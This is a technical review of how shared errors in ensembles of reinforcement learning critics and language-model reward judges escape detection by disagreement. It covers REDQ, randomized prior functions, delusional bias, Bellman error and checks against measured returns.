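| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

Independence is easier to arrange with value functions, because two returns measured from the same state and action, under one fixed policy and with fresh randomness each time, have independent noise. Independence is more doubtful for learned anchors. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, Llama and Mistral. The rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two anchors that each measured true quality plus independent noise could not have a negative correlation, apart from sampling error, so the conditions for the correction were probably not met on open-ended prompts.

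A program can check the answers to the mathematics problems. Among problems with at least one correct candidate, the two anchors ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time. The ensemble under test did so 62% of the time, so the anchors were not much more accurate than the judges they were meant to check.

### Results from real judges

The main experiment used five reward models (three DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral), with a Llama-based model as the anchor. Two small language models generated the answers. Four of the five reward models together had an effective ensemble size of 1.56 with one generator and 1.49 with the other. With best-of-32 selection, using four reward models instead of one reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 in one case and from 1.27 to 0.69 in the other. Quality loss fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

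These figures come from a single group of four judges, so they do not separate the effect of adding judges from that of which judges were added. The estimate of effective size also depends on a single learned anchor. Independent noise in the anchor would make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are, so the true size would be above 1.5. Errors that the anchor shares with the judges could mean the true size is below 1.5.

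A second experiment avoided both problems. It tested all 31 combinations of the five judges on mathematics problems and checked the answers exactly. With 32 candidates for each of 120 test problems, the five judges combined selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. They also overstated quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average at selecting correct answers. The generator solved only about 3% of the items, so these differences rest on few correct answers.

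Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a guarantee from the two-anchor method. Their certificate estimates the error variance from pairs of answers, adds an allowance for sampling error and uses the total to set a limit on overstatement and quality loss. They applied it to the mathematics problems, with exact checking as one anchor and the Llama-based model as the other. With 80 pairs, the median variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 settings, the resulting limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. The certificate was valid but uninformative, and they calculate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

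### Ensemble spread as epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers treat ensemble spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and would remain regardless. Whether spread measures epistemic uncertainty depends on what varies between the members.

In an ordinary ensemble, members differ only in their starting weights and other private randomness, u_k, so disagreement depends on u_k alone. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) also varies the training data between members, to help agents explore. As *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes the method, one network has K output heads, each with its own starting weights and target network. A random mask determines which stored experiences each head may train on. The agent picks one head and acts on its values for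 a whole episode, so it can pursue one guess consistently.

The masks give the heads partly different data, so some of the error due to the data, c, can appear as disagreement. But all the heads train on data from one replay buffer, so most of them will still share any error its contents cause.

Whether members share a target also affects how much they disagree. Suppose one state leads to a second with no reward, three members value the second state at 4, 6 and 8, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With separate targets, the members learn 3.6, 5.4 and 7.2 for the first state. With a shared target computed from their average, all three learn 5.4. The average prediction is the same, so sharing the target removes the disagreement without making the prediction more accurate.

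Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified a gap that resampling cannot fill. If an agent has never received a reward, every resample of its data contains only zeros. All members may then learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited, and their agreement gives it no reason to explore. The proposed remedy has four steps:

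1. Give each member a trainable network and a second network with random weights that never change, called its prior function.
2. Define the member's prediction as the sum of the two.
3. Train the first network so that the sum fits a perturbed or resampled copy of the data.
4. Repeat with a different prior function for each member.

At a visited state whose target is 0, a member whose prior function gives 0.7 learns to add −0.7, and a member whose prior gives −0.4 learns to add 0.4, so both predict 0. At an unvisited state, no training data makes the trainable part cancel the prior, so the members usually differ. For linear models with normally distributed noise, the paper proves that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs that follows from the prior and the data. With neural networks, the procedure only approximates such sampling.

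Randomised priors make disagreement a better sign of missing data. They do little to reveal errors that training produces at visited states, because with enough capacity and training the members agree there by design, even when the targets are wrong. Even the exact result for linear models assumes that the true function is linear.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete. They count bias as part of epistemic uncertainty because a better model or learning procedure would reduce it. An ordinary ensemble's spread leaves out both b and the variance of c.

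One demonstration uses an artificial curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and varies smoothly with much noise on the right. Each network in the ensemble predicts both a value and the amount of noise around it. On the left, the networks all miss the true curve in the same way, so their predictions differ little. They also predict far too much noise there, because they learn the noise level from their own prediction errors and so count as noise an error that a better model could remove. With a bias of 2 and a true noise variance of 0.1, a network that fitted its errors perfectly would predict a noise variance of 4.1 (2² + 0.1).

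Jiménez and colleagues measured the missing variance by generating 20 independent data sets from the same curve and training ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across these 200 networks than across the ten members of an ordinary ensemble. Bootstrapped ensembles also underestimated the full variance. The researchers recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

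Others think the parts of uncertainty that ensembles miss matter less. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) agrees that such ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, but reports that this appeared to be the largest part of epistemic uncertainty in its experiments. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that a model's spread cannot encode its bias if the model meets a condition called epistemic calibration. Jiménez and colleagues hold that bias prevents any global estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but the 2026 paper argues that a model meeting this condition can be trusted locally. Both positions are compatible with the identification limit, and users still need outside evidence that training randomness is the largest part of their ensemble's epistemic uncertainty or that their model is epistemically calibrated.

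### Where disagreement remains useful

Disagreement can show where more training data would help. In a second square-wave test, Krogh and Vedelsby started five networks with one training example, then repeatedly added the input on which the networks disagreed most, chosen from 800 random inputs. The ensemble became more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen examples, and its results varied less between runs.

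Afrin and Shihab ran a similar test with a language model, training it on pairs of better and worse answers. They chose prompts either by high disagreement between judges or at random. Over three training runs, the model trained on high-disagreement prompts scored 0.023 higher on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the difference could be due to chance. The square-wave examples came with correct answers, whereas here the judges' own average decided which answer in each pair was better. This difference may matter because choosing other prompts could not correct an error that the judges shared.

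The best evidence that disagreement can warn of error comes from *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026). Zerhoudi had six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, then compared the averaged predictions with real survey results. A prediction counted as invalid if it was clearly more than ten percentage points off. For predictions about a single country, the models disagreed more on an invalid prediction than on a valid one 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For predicted differences between two countries, where part of the shared error cancelled, the figure was 87%.

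About 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country. Subtracting one country's prediction from another's removes this constant part, so a larger share of the remaining error shows up as disagreement between models. Zerhoudi tested this explanation by estimating the constant error for each question from seven countries and subtracting it from the predictions for the other five. This reduced the mean error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points but left disagreement unchanged, because the same correction applied to every model.

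An agent choosing between actions also relies on differences in their values. If a shared error raises the value of every action equally, it cancels in the comparison, so disagreement about the difference between two actions' values may be a better warning than disagreement about either value. The survey results make this plausible for value functions but do not test it.

Even for differences between countries, low disagreement between members was weak evidence of accuracy. Before any filtering, 63.7% of the predicted differences that the survey data could settle were invalid. Sending the fifth of predictions with the most disagreement to human checkers reduced the invalid share of the rest to 54.8%.

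## Tests on problems whose true values can be computed

In a problem small enough to solve exactly, an experimenter can measure errors that the members' outputs alone may not reveal. If the experimenter knows the rewards and the probability that each action leads to each next state, a program can compute Q* by calculating the exact target for every state and action, then repeating with the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 an error of 100 falls below 0.003 after 100 rounds. Subtracting Q* from a member's prediction then gives that member's signed error at every state and action. The comparison has no noise, and the experimenter can introduce sources of error one at a time.

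A small training loss does not show that predictions are close to the true values, because the targets can be wrong too. If every prediction is 10 too high and γ = 0.99, every target is 9.9 too high, so the errors make predictions and targets differ by only 0.1. If all members of an ensemble had this error, they would agree with each other and appear almost fully trained.

### Adding sources of error one at a time

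Fu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on eight small problems. Four were grid mazes of 16 by 16 or 64 by 64 cells. In some, the network received the agent's position as a vector of random numbers, which makes cells hard to tell apart. The other four were a row of states where one wrong move sends the agent back to the start, a random graph of 256 states, and simplified versions of two control tasks (swinging up a pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley). To compare results across problems, they divided returns and value errors by the return of the best policy.

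The learners were three variants of fitted Q-iteration (FQI), the name for repeated fitting to targets from a frozen network:

| Variant | Targets | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-FQI | Exact averages over possible next states | Every state and action |
| Sampled-FQI | One observed reward and next state each | A fresh sample each round |
| Replay-FQI | One observed reward and next state each | A sample from stored past experience |

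Replay-FQI closely resembles DQN. Exact-FQI uses no sampled data, so c, the error due to the shared data, is zero, and only b and u_k remain. The networks had two hidden layers of 4 to 256 units each. A table, which can represent any Q-function, served as a reference.

### The best function the network could represent

The central diagnostic compares two errors for each size of network:

1. Fit the network directly to Q* and record the largest remaining error. This is the projection error, and it comes from the network's limited capacity.
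2. Train the same network with Exact-FQI and record the largest error of the function it settles on.

If the second error is larger than the first, the difference comes from bootstrapping, because the network had complete data and could have represented a better function.

A calculation separate from the experiments shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose one state leads to a second with no reward, the second ends the episode with a reward of 10, and γ = 0.9. The true values are 9 and 10, but the network cannot distinguish the states, so it must give both the same value. The best single value is 9.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in each state. If bootstrapping starts from 9.5, the targets are 8.55 and 10, so the next fit is 9.275. Further rounds lower it to 9.09, which is 0.09 too high in the first state and 0.91 too low in the second. Every member with this limitation would end at 9.09, whatever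 its starting weights, so they would all agree exactly.

In the experiments, smaller networks earned lower returns and often ended far from the best function they could represent. Larger networks had smaller errors and ended closer to the best function they could represent. Fu and colleagues suggest that a bootstrapping network must be able to represent the solution and all the intermediate Q-functions on the way to it.

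These results are good evidence that small networks have large bias, but they do not measure how much error an ensemble would share. Fu and colleagues averaged the largest absolute error over problems and training runs, so two runs with errors of +3 and −3 would give the same figure as two runs with errors of +3. Networks of one design should largely share the projection error, because it depends on the design and on how much weight each state receives in the fit. They share the bootstrapping gap only if different starting weights lead to similar solutions, and signed errors from each run would show whether they do.

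Fu and colleagues also show that if every fit comes within δ of its target at every state and action, the error against Q* is eventually at most δ/(1 − γ), because each round adds at most δ to γ times the previous error. With δ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.0. The error in the long chain with a shared error of 0.3 at every state approached this limit, so an error that always has the same sign is the worst case the bound allows. A related bound on the return lost by following the resulting policy is 2γδ/(1 − γ)², which is 54 for the same numbers and too loose to be useful.

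Divergence, in which the estimates grow without limit, was rare. The largest estimate exceeded ten times the largest true value in 0.9% of the experiments with networks. Fu and colleagues show how divergence can still happen by repeating a textbook example with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, where w is the only weight. All rewards are zero, and the learner trains only on the move from the first state to the second. Each round replaces w with 2γw, so with γ = 0.9 the weight grows 357-fold in ten rounds.

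If members with separate targets started with weights of different signs, some estimates would rise and others would fall, and the disagreement would reveal the problem. Error at the two states with a common value of 9.09 is harder to detect, because the estimates there converge and agree.

### Sampling, moving targets and shifting data

To isolate sampling error, Fu and colleagues recorded the sequence of Q-functions from a normal run and repeated each fit with different amounts of data. They computed the targets from the same recorded functions each time, so differences in the exact error came from the data. More samples reduced the error. Sampling from a replay buffer gave the lowest error even on the current policy's states, although much of the buffer came from older policies. Larger networks still earned higher returns despite overfitting, because the bias of small networks reduced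 returns more than overfitting did.

They then tested two kinds of non-stationarity separately, starting with the moving target. In Exact-FQI they replaced the usual target with α times that target plus 1 − α times the current prediction, so a smaller α makes the target move more slowly. In most cases, learning was fastest and final returns were highest with the ordinary setting of α = 1, whereas slowing the target should have helped if its movement were a major cause of error. Slower targets, such as α = 0.1, gave slightly higher final returns only for the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer.

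The second was the shift in training data as the policy changes. In tests with 256-unit networks, how much the weighting of states and actions changed between rounds had little relation to returns. Giving more weight to states with large training errors caused the greatest shift but still performed well. Broad coverage of states and actions mattered more than a steady distribution.

The finding that neither change did much harm applies only to each change on its own. The data-shift test compared returns, so it could have missed value errors that did not change the agent's choices. The tests also kept the rules of each problem fixed and did not address the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn.

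### Delusional bias

A network's limits also restrict which policies it can represent. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) identified a resulting error, which they named delusional bias. The Q-learning target uses the best action in each next state, chosen separately, so it can combine choices that no single function the network can represent would make. The target then describes a future that no available policy can reach.

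Their example has four states in a row, with no discounting. In each state the agent can stop or advance. Advancing from state 4 ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping in state 1 pays 0.3 and usually ends the episode, but with probability 0.1 it moves the agent to state 4. All other rewards are zero. The value function has only two weights, w₁ and w₂:

| State and action | Formula | After Q-learning | With the best weights |
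|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stop | w₂ | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| State 1, advance | 0.8w₁ | −0.19 | −1.60 |
| State 2, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2, advance | 0.8w₁ | −0.19 | −1.60 |
| State 3, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3, advance | −w₁ | 0.24 | 2.00 |
| State 4, stop | w₂ | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| State 4, advance | −w₁ | 0.24 | 2.00 |

Advancing everywhere would earn 2, but the function cannot represent that policy because it values advancing above stopping in state 2 only if w₁ is positive, and in state 3 only if w₁ is negative. The best policy it can represent stops in state 1 and advances in state 4, earning 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

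Q-learning does not find this policy. A negative w₁ gives state 3 a high value, and bootstrapping then raises the estimated value of advancing in state 2. Fitting that higher estimate pushes w₁ upwards, which lowers the value of state 3 again. When the agent explores by choosing at random half the time, these conflicting updates settle at w₁ ≈ −0.235 and w₂ ≈ 0.279. The agent then stops in both state 1 and state 4 and earns 0.3. The limits of the function account for 1.5 of the lost return, and the conflicting updates account for the other 0.2.

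Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning in this example must end with −w₁ no greater than w₂, so every member of an ensemble would rate stopping in state 4 at least as highly as advancing. The members' average weights would satisfy the same inequality, so the ensemble would make the same mistake for any K.

Removing the conflicting updates lets Q-learning find the best policy it can express. Lu and colleagues' general solution stores several candidate values for each action, along with the choices each value assumes, and discards any value whose assumptions no function in the class can satisfy. They tested it on 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 grids, with four or five random features for each state and action. Ordinary methods produced policies worth zero in 9 of 10 runs on the smaller grid and in all 10 on the larger. Each run used different random features, so the failures did not depend on one unlucky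 set. The new method's policies were worth nearly as much as the best possible policy.

Lu and colleagues write that more expressive networks, more data and more computation do not solve the problem, but Fu and colleagues found that large networks removed most of the bias they measured. These findings are compatible because a particular small problem may not require the network to make a certain combination of choices, even though any network of fixed size has some combination it cannot make.

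### Ensemble size when the errors change

*Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* examines how many ensemble members, M, to include when the target uses their lowest estimate. In its first example, the true value of both actions in state s is sin(s), so the error can be calculated exactly. Each of the five members is a polynomial fitted to ten noisy values. The program picks M members at random, takes their lowest estimate for each action, and uses the higher of the two as the target. With M = 2 the target was too high in most states, and larger values of M made it too low. M = 3 worked better at low noise and M = 4 at high noise.

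The method's bounds show a similar dependence. With 30 actions and errors of up to 0.5 in two members and up to 0.4 in the rest, the target is too high on average when M is below 4 and too low when M is above 9. Approximation errors change during training, so a value of M that suits one stage may not suit another.

A simple case shows what happens without the bounds' assumption that errors are independent and centred on zero. For n equally good actions and independent errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε, a formula in the paper's proofs gives the average error before discounting as ε(1 − 2f). Here f is the product of i/(i + 1/M) for i from 1 to n. The second column below applies this to four actions, and the last two add a shared error of 0.5 for every action and member:

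| M | ε = 1, no shared error | ε = 1, shared error 0.5 | ε = 0.1, shared error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 4 | −0.24 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 10 | −0.63 | −0.13 | 0.44 |

With ε = 1, taking the minimum over ten members hides most of the shared error because it adds an opposite error of similar size. If training later reduces the noise to 0.1, that opposite error almost disappears and the target is 0.44 too high. The members can therefore share an error even if the average error is small at one stage of training.

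The proposed algorithm, AdaEQ, adjusts M during training. For each member, it calculates the standard deviation of the differences between predictions and the returns measured along a test run. It increases M if the average of these standard deviations is above a threshold and reduces M if it is below. However, a constant error has a standard deviation of zero. If every member were 4 too high in every state, AdaEQ would reduce M, which would raise the targets further.

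In three training runs on each of three simulated walking and hopping robots, AdaEQ kept the average error against measured returns closer to zero than plain averaging did, and its agents earned more reward. These results show that adjusting M can help, but averaging the error over states can hide errors of opposite sign.

### Wrong values with acceptable policies

In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), Ren, Zhu and colleagues compared learned values and policies with exact solutions on 1,000 randomly generated problems. Each problem had 10 states, 5 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99, so no state could be worth more than 100. They added random noise to the estimates to imitate approximation error. One of the methods they tested was double Q-learning, which usually gives values that are too low rather than too high because it uses one estimate to choose an action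 and another to value it.

| Method | Average value error | Return lost by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +33.15 | 0.73 |
| Double Q-learning | −16.36 | 0.68 |
| Ren and colleagues' method | +0.53 | 0.62 |

The third method puts a lower bound on the targets, which it calculates from an approximate model of the problem. In this test, the model was built from 10 samples for each state and action. The method made the average value error more than 60 times smaller than Q-learning's, but the policy's return improved by only 0.11. At γ = 0.99, a constant upward error of about 0.33 per update is enough to explain a value error of 33.

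Ren and colleagues attribute the good policies to the structure of the problems. Every action leads to many possible states, so an agent can recover from most choices and many policies are nearly optimal. They warn that value errors matter much more in tasks where an early choice commits the agent to one branch. Good returns on problems that allow recovery are therefore weak evidence that the values are accurate.

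A second experiment used a problem with such a commitment. In the first state, staying gives a reward of 1.1 per step, while leaving gives 1 and moves the agent permanently to a state that gives 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, always staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. When the estimates contain uniform noise between −1 and 1, double Q-learning can settle on average at 100.16, 101.16 or the correct 110. At the lowest value, noise makes the two actions hard to tell apart, so the agent stays only 62% of the time.

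Ren and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with normally distributed noise, all starting from a value of 100. After 200,000 updates, nearly a third had not found the best solution. Ensemble members that start from the same values could therefore agree on about 100 early in training, then disagree as some of them move away from that value.

A test based on the policy's own returns also cannot detect this error. Ren and colleagues prove that each value at which double Q-learning can settle is the true value of the policy that the noisy choices produce. An agent that stays 62% of the time does earn about 100.16. Because the estimate matches Q^π but is off from Q* by almost 10, only a comparison with the optimal solution reveals the error.

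### Measuring the shared error of an ensemble

These four studies measured the largest error, the average error or the value of the policy. Measuring the error that members share requires signed errors from every member:

1. Choose a problem with known rewards and transition probabilities. Compute Q*, and also Q^π for the policy the agent follows.
2. Train K members exactly as the real system would, with the same sharing of data and targets.
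3. Subtract the true value from each member's prediction at every state and action, keeping the sign.
4. Average these errors across members, separately for each state and action. The result estimates b + c.
5. Map the average over states, and do the same for the difference between the two best actions, since that difference determines the agent's choice.
6. Repeat the training with one possible cause removed, and see where the map changes.

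In step 4, the average over members still contains some member-specific error because K is finite. If the members' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and K is 25, the average has a standard error of 0.1, so a shared error of 0.4 would be easy to detect. Averaging over states before members would be a mistake, because an error of +4 in one state could cancel an error of −4 in another. If the members share targets, the experimenter also needs to train the whole ensemble several times to average out random errors in those targets.

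Several changes are useful in step 6:

| Change | If the shared error falls, a likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Fit the members directly to Q* | Bootstrapping |
| Use a larger network | Limited capacity |
| Use exact targets for all states and actions | Sampling error or missing data |
| Average over ensembles trained on separate data sets | The shared data, c |

In the earlier example with two indistinguishable states, the map would show a shared error of −0.91 in the second state. Fitting directly to the true values would shrink the error to −0.5, and a network that could distinguish the states would eliminate it. The underlying cause is therefore limited capacity, and bootstrapping makes its effect worse. The causes generally interact in this way, so their separate effects need not add up to the total.

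### What does not carry over to large problems

The main obstacle is that nobody can compute Q* for most Atari games or robots, so steps 3 to 5 have no exact values to use. Also, Exact-FQI trains on every state and action, while a real agent sees only a small fraction of them. The members of the agent's ensemble may share errors on the unseen states and actions that no small problem would reproduce.

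The benefit of a large network also depends on its size relative to the problem. Fu and colleagues' largest grid had at most 4,096 states, while a network with two layers of 256 units has 65,536 weights between those layers alone. No practical network is that large compared with the number of possible screens in a video game. Fu and colleagues found that larger networks learned faster and better on simulated robots, but there they measured returns, not value errors. The 0.9% divergence rate was also measured on their particular problems and settings.

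Networks of any size can fail to distinguish states, train on their own errors and combine choices that they cannot make together. Lu and colleagues left open the question of how common delusional bias is in large systems.

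## Checking value estimates against measured returns

Where exact true values are out of reach, anyone who can run the agent can still measure its returns. The standard check has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy and the ensemble, and let the agent act for whole episodes.
2. Record the ensemble's prediction for each state the agent visits and the action it takes there.
3. Add up the discounted rewards that followed each action.
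4. Subtract this measured return from the prediction. The difference is the residual.

In the earlier episode with rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and γ = 0.9, the returns from the three steps are 2.62, 1.8 and 2. If the ensemble predicted 4, 3 and 2.5, the residuals (prediction minus return) are 1.38, 1.2 and 0.5. Each return depends on chance, but its average over many episodes is Q^π, the true value of the policy that produced it. The average residual therefore estimates both the size and the sign of the ensemble's error. The three returns here all include the final reward, so they provide less information than three independent measurements would.

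Two papers on overestimation established this kind of comparison in deep reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver compared DQN's average predictions on Atari games with the returns its policies earned and found that the predictions were too high. They proposed Double DQN, which applies double Q-learning to deep networks. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger also found overestimation on simulated robots. Their method, TD3, builds its target from the lower of two estimates.

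Such corrections can go too far, so the sign of the residual matters. In *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning*, Peer, Tessler and colleagues (2021) analyse an estimator that chooses an action with one set of samples and estimates its value with the other sets. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 and the estimator picks the worse one 20% of the time, its average estimate is 9.6, or 0.4 too low. They found that overestimation hurts performance in some problems and underestimation hurts it in others. Their proof assumes independent samples that are right on average. If every set overvalued both actions by 3, the average estimate would be 2.6 too high.

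### REDQ

In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) used measured returns to study why an ensemble helps when an agent makes many updates from little data. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for controlling robots. SAC trains a policy network to choose actions for which its value functions, called critics, estimate high returns. It normally updates the critics once per environment step. With more updates, the agent can learn more from each step, but errors in the critics can also pass through the targets more times before new data arrive.

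Their method, REDQ, uses ten critics and 20 updates per step. Each update works as follows:

1. Pick two of the ten critics at random and take the lower of their estimates for the next state.
2. Build one target from that estimate and the observed reward.
3. Fit all ten critics to this target.

After the 20 updates, REDQ adjusts the policy once, towards actions with a high average value across the ten critics.

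To measure the bias, Chen and colleagues ran episodes from random starting states with the current policy and compared the ensemble's average prediction with the discounted return at each step. Returns can change greatly during training, so they divided each residual by the absolute value of the policy's average return. A residual of −20 becomes −0.2 when the average return is 100 and −0.05 when it is 400. They reported the mean and standard deviation of these normalised residuals across states and actions. The mean shows whether predictions are generally too high or too low, and the standard deviation shows how uneven the bias is.

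The main comparison used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with five training runs per method. All three methods made 20 updates per step and differed only in how they built the target:

| Method | Estimate used in the target | Average bias on Ant | Spread of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDQ | Lower of two randomly chosen critics | Small, negative and nearly constant | Very low for most of training |
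| AVG | Average of all critics | Slightly closer to zero than REDQ's | Higher than REDQ's |
| SAC-20 | Lower of its two critics | Fluctuating | High |

REDQ learned much faster than AVG and SAC-20. AVG did much better than SAC-20, which Chen and colleagues attribute to AVG's lower spread of bias. Trends were similar on the other three simulated robots. On Humanoid, SAC-20 performed poorly even though its average bias was a little closer to zero than REDQ's, so an average bias near zero is weak evidence of good value estimates.

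Further tests on Ant varied one setting at a time. Raising the number of updates per step from 1 to 20 barely changed REDQ's bias but made SAC's larger and less stable. Larger ensembles generally had a steadier average bias, a lower spread and better scores, and even five critics helped a lot. Taking the minimum over more critics lowered the average bias until the values became too low for the agent to learn well.

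A theorem in the paper explains why these two settings behave differently. If the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the expected bias that one update introduces depends on how many critics enter the minimum but not on ensemble size. Adding critics to the ensemble only reduces the variance of their average. The assumption excludes shared error, as it did for Averaged-DQN. If every critic overvalues the next state by 2, the lower of any two estimates rises by 2, regardless of ensemble size.

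The measurements are more informative about shared error than the theorem is. Chen and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten critics before subtracting the return, which removed most of the error specific to individual critics. REDQ's steady negative bias is therefore mostly error that its critics share. The bias was also similar across the five runs, which suggests that much of it comes from the training procedure.

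Low bias does not fully explain REDQ's scores. In a variant called Weighted, the target averages the lower estimate over every possible pair of critics. The mean and spread of its bias were similar to REDQ's, but it scored worse on Ant and Hopper, about the same on Humanoid and slightly better on Walker2d. Chen and colleagues suggest that REDQ's random targets may reduce overfitting or help the agent explore.

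### Uniform and uneven bias

Chen and colleagues argue that the spread matters as much as the mean, and credit the underlying point to the Double DQN paper. As in the earlier five-member example, only an uneven bias can change the agent's choice:

| | Action A | Action B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 9 | A |
| Prediction with a uniform bias of +5 | 15 | 14 | A |
| Prediction with biases of −1 and +1 | 9 | 10 | B |

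The average bias in the last row is zero, but the agent makes the wrong choice.

A uniform bias can still do harm in tasks where episodes end. The value after the end is zero by definition, so bootstrapping adds the bias only to actions that continue the episode. Suppose stopping gives a reward of 10, continuing has a true value of 8, and the next state's value is overestimated by 5. With γ = 0.9, the target for continuing is 12.5, so the agent learns not to stop.

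The standard deviation in REDQ is also an indirect measure of the unevenness that affects choices. It is computed across actions the policy took in different states, whereas a choice depends on the estimates for different actions in one state. A bias of +5 for every action in one state and −5 for every action in another gives a large standard deviation without changing the order of the actions in either state. The standard deviation can also be low when the error is large for an action the policy never takes.

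Randomness in the returns also inflates the standard deviation. If the true bias varies across states with a standard deviation of 1, and the returns vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 5, the residuals have a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. A high standard deviation could therefore come mainly from noisy returns. REDQ's very low standard deviations limit how much either the bias or the returns could have varied.

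The measured return must also be the same quantity that the critics predict. SAC and REDQ add an entropy bonus to their targets to encourage varied actions, but Chen and colleagues define the true value as the standard discounted return. If their measured returns omitted the bonus, some of the bias they measured came from this difference.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) reports the mean and variance of normalised bias for three critic configurations. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from a batch of examples. In one configuration, learning failed, and both the mean and variance of the bias were significantly higher than in the other two. The paper traces the failure to the step in which the critic evaluates the policy's current actions, which can differ greatly from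 the stored actions. The paper does not compare ensemble sizes, but an ensemble whose members all used the faulty configuration would probably share the resulting error.

Some recent work on ensembles infers lower bias from other measurements. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from their lowest estimate for the next state. On six simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting, the best multiple (0.2) improved average scores by 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC. In tests on recorded data, the method also reduced disagreement among the critics, which Soffair and Katz treat as confirmation that it reduces overestimation.

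The experiments did not compare the values with measured returns, so the results support the claim about scores better than the claim about bias. The penalty depends on disagreement between members, so it can correct a shared error only by accident. For example, the five members from earlier predict between 9.8 and 10.2 for a true value of 6. Subtracting 0.2 standard deviations from the lowest estimate reduces it from 9.8 to 9.77, which leaves almost all of the shared error of 4.

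One of Soffair and Katz's own results also shows that disagreement is a weak measure of quality. On the simulated cheetah, disagreement was uniformly low with and without the penalty. They suggest that the task is simple and that all the methods probably settled on similar, suboptimal policies.

The analysis in *CARE-VI* assumes a limit on the critics' bias. Comparing the critics' estimates with measured returns is one way to check such a limit on the states the policy visits.

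### Small Bellman errors

Another common measurement is the Bellman error, the gap between a prediction and its bootstrapped target. It needs no complete episodes, and training already reduces it. However, it can be small even when every prediction is far too high, as in the earlier example of a small training loss. If e is the error of the current prediction and e′ is the error at the next state, then, apart from chance variation in the reward and next state,

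Bellman error = e − γe′

Errors of the same sign therefore partly cancel. With γ = 0.99, two value functions could compare as follows:

| Value function | Size of its value errors | Size of its Bellman errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 too high in every state | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 too high and 1 too low in alternate states | 1 | 1.99 |

Of two value functions, the one with the smaller Bellman errors can be ten times less accurate, because errors in its values can cancel between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues made this argument in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) and concluded that the size of the Bellman error is only weakly related to the accuracy of the values, even when the error is measured over every state and action.

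They also showed that incomplete data allow infinitely many wrong value functions to have zero Bellman error. Suppose the data contain one step with a reward of 1 and no record of what happened after the next state. With γ = 0.9, a value function can assign 4 to the next state and 4.6 to the current one, or 40 to the next state and 37 to the current one. Both pairs have zero Bellman error on the recorded step. Ensemble members that share targets and a network design may well settle on similar wrong values.

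Comparing predictions with measured returns avoids the cancellation because the comparison includes the errors at every step to the end of the episode. For any completed run, the residual at the first step (the prediction minus the return) equals the discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the run, because the intermediate predictions drop out. A seemingly negligible Bellman error of 0.1 at every step therefore adds up to a residual of about 10 in a long run with γ = 0.99.

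This difference matters for methods that adjust themselves during training. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* introduces AEA, which computes its target from the average of the critics plus a multiplier times their disagreement. AEA raises the multiplier when the critics' estimates are higher than their targets for most of a batch, and reduces it when they are lower. The rule doesn't use measured returns. If every prediction is 10 too high, the estimates slightly exceed the targets, so AEA raises the targets further.

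The paper proves that AEA removes the average bias under certain conditions. This requires a multiplier equal to the negative of the bias divided by the average disagreement. For the five members between 9.8 and 10.2, the average gap between pairs is 0.2, so removing a bias of 4 would require a multiplier of −20. AEA keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1, so it could correct the estimate by at most 0.2.

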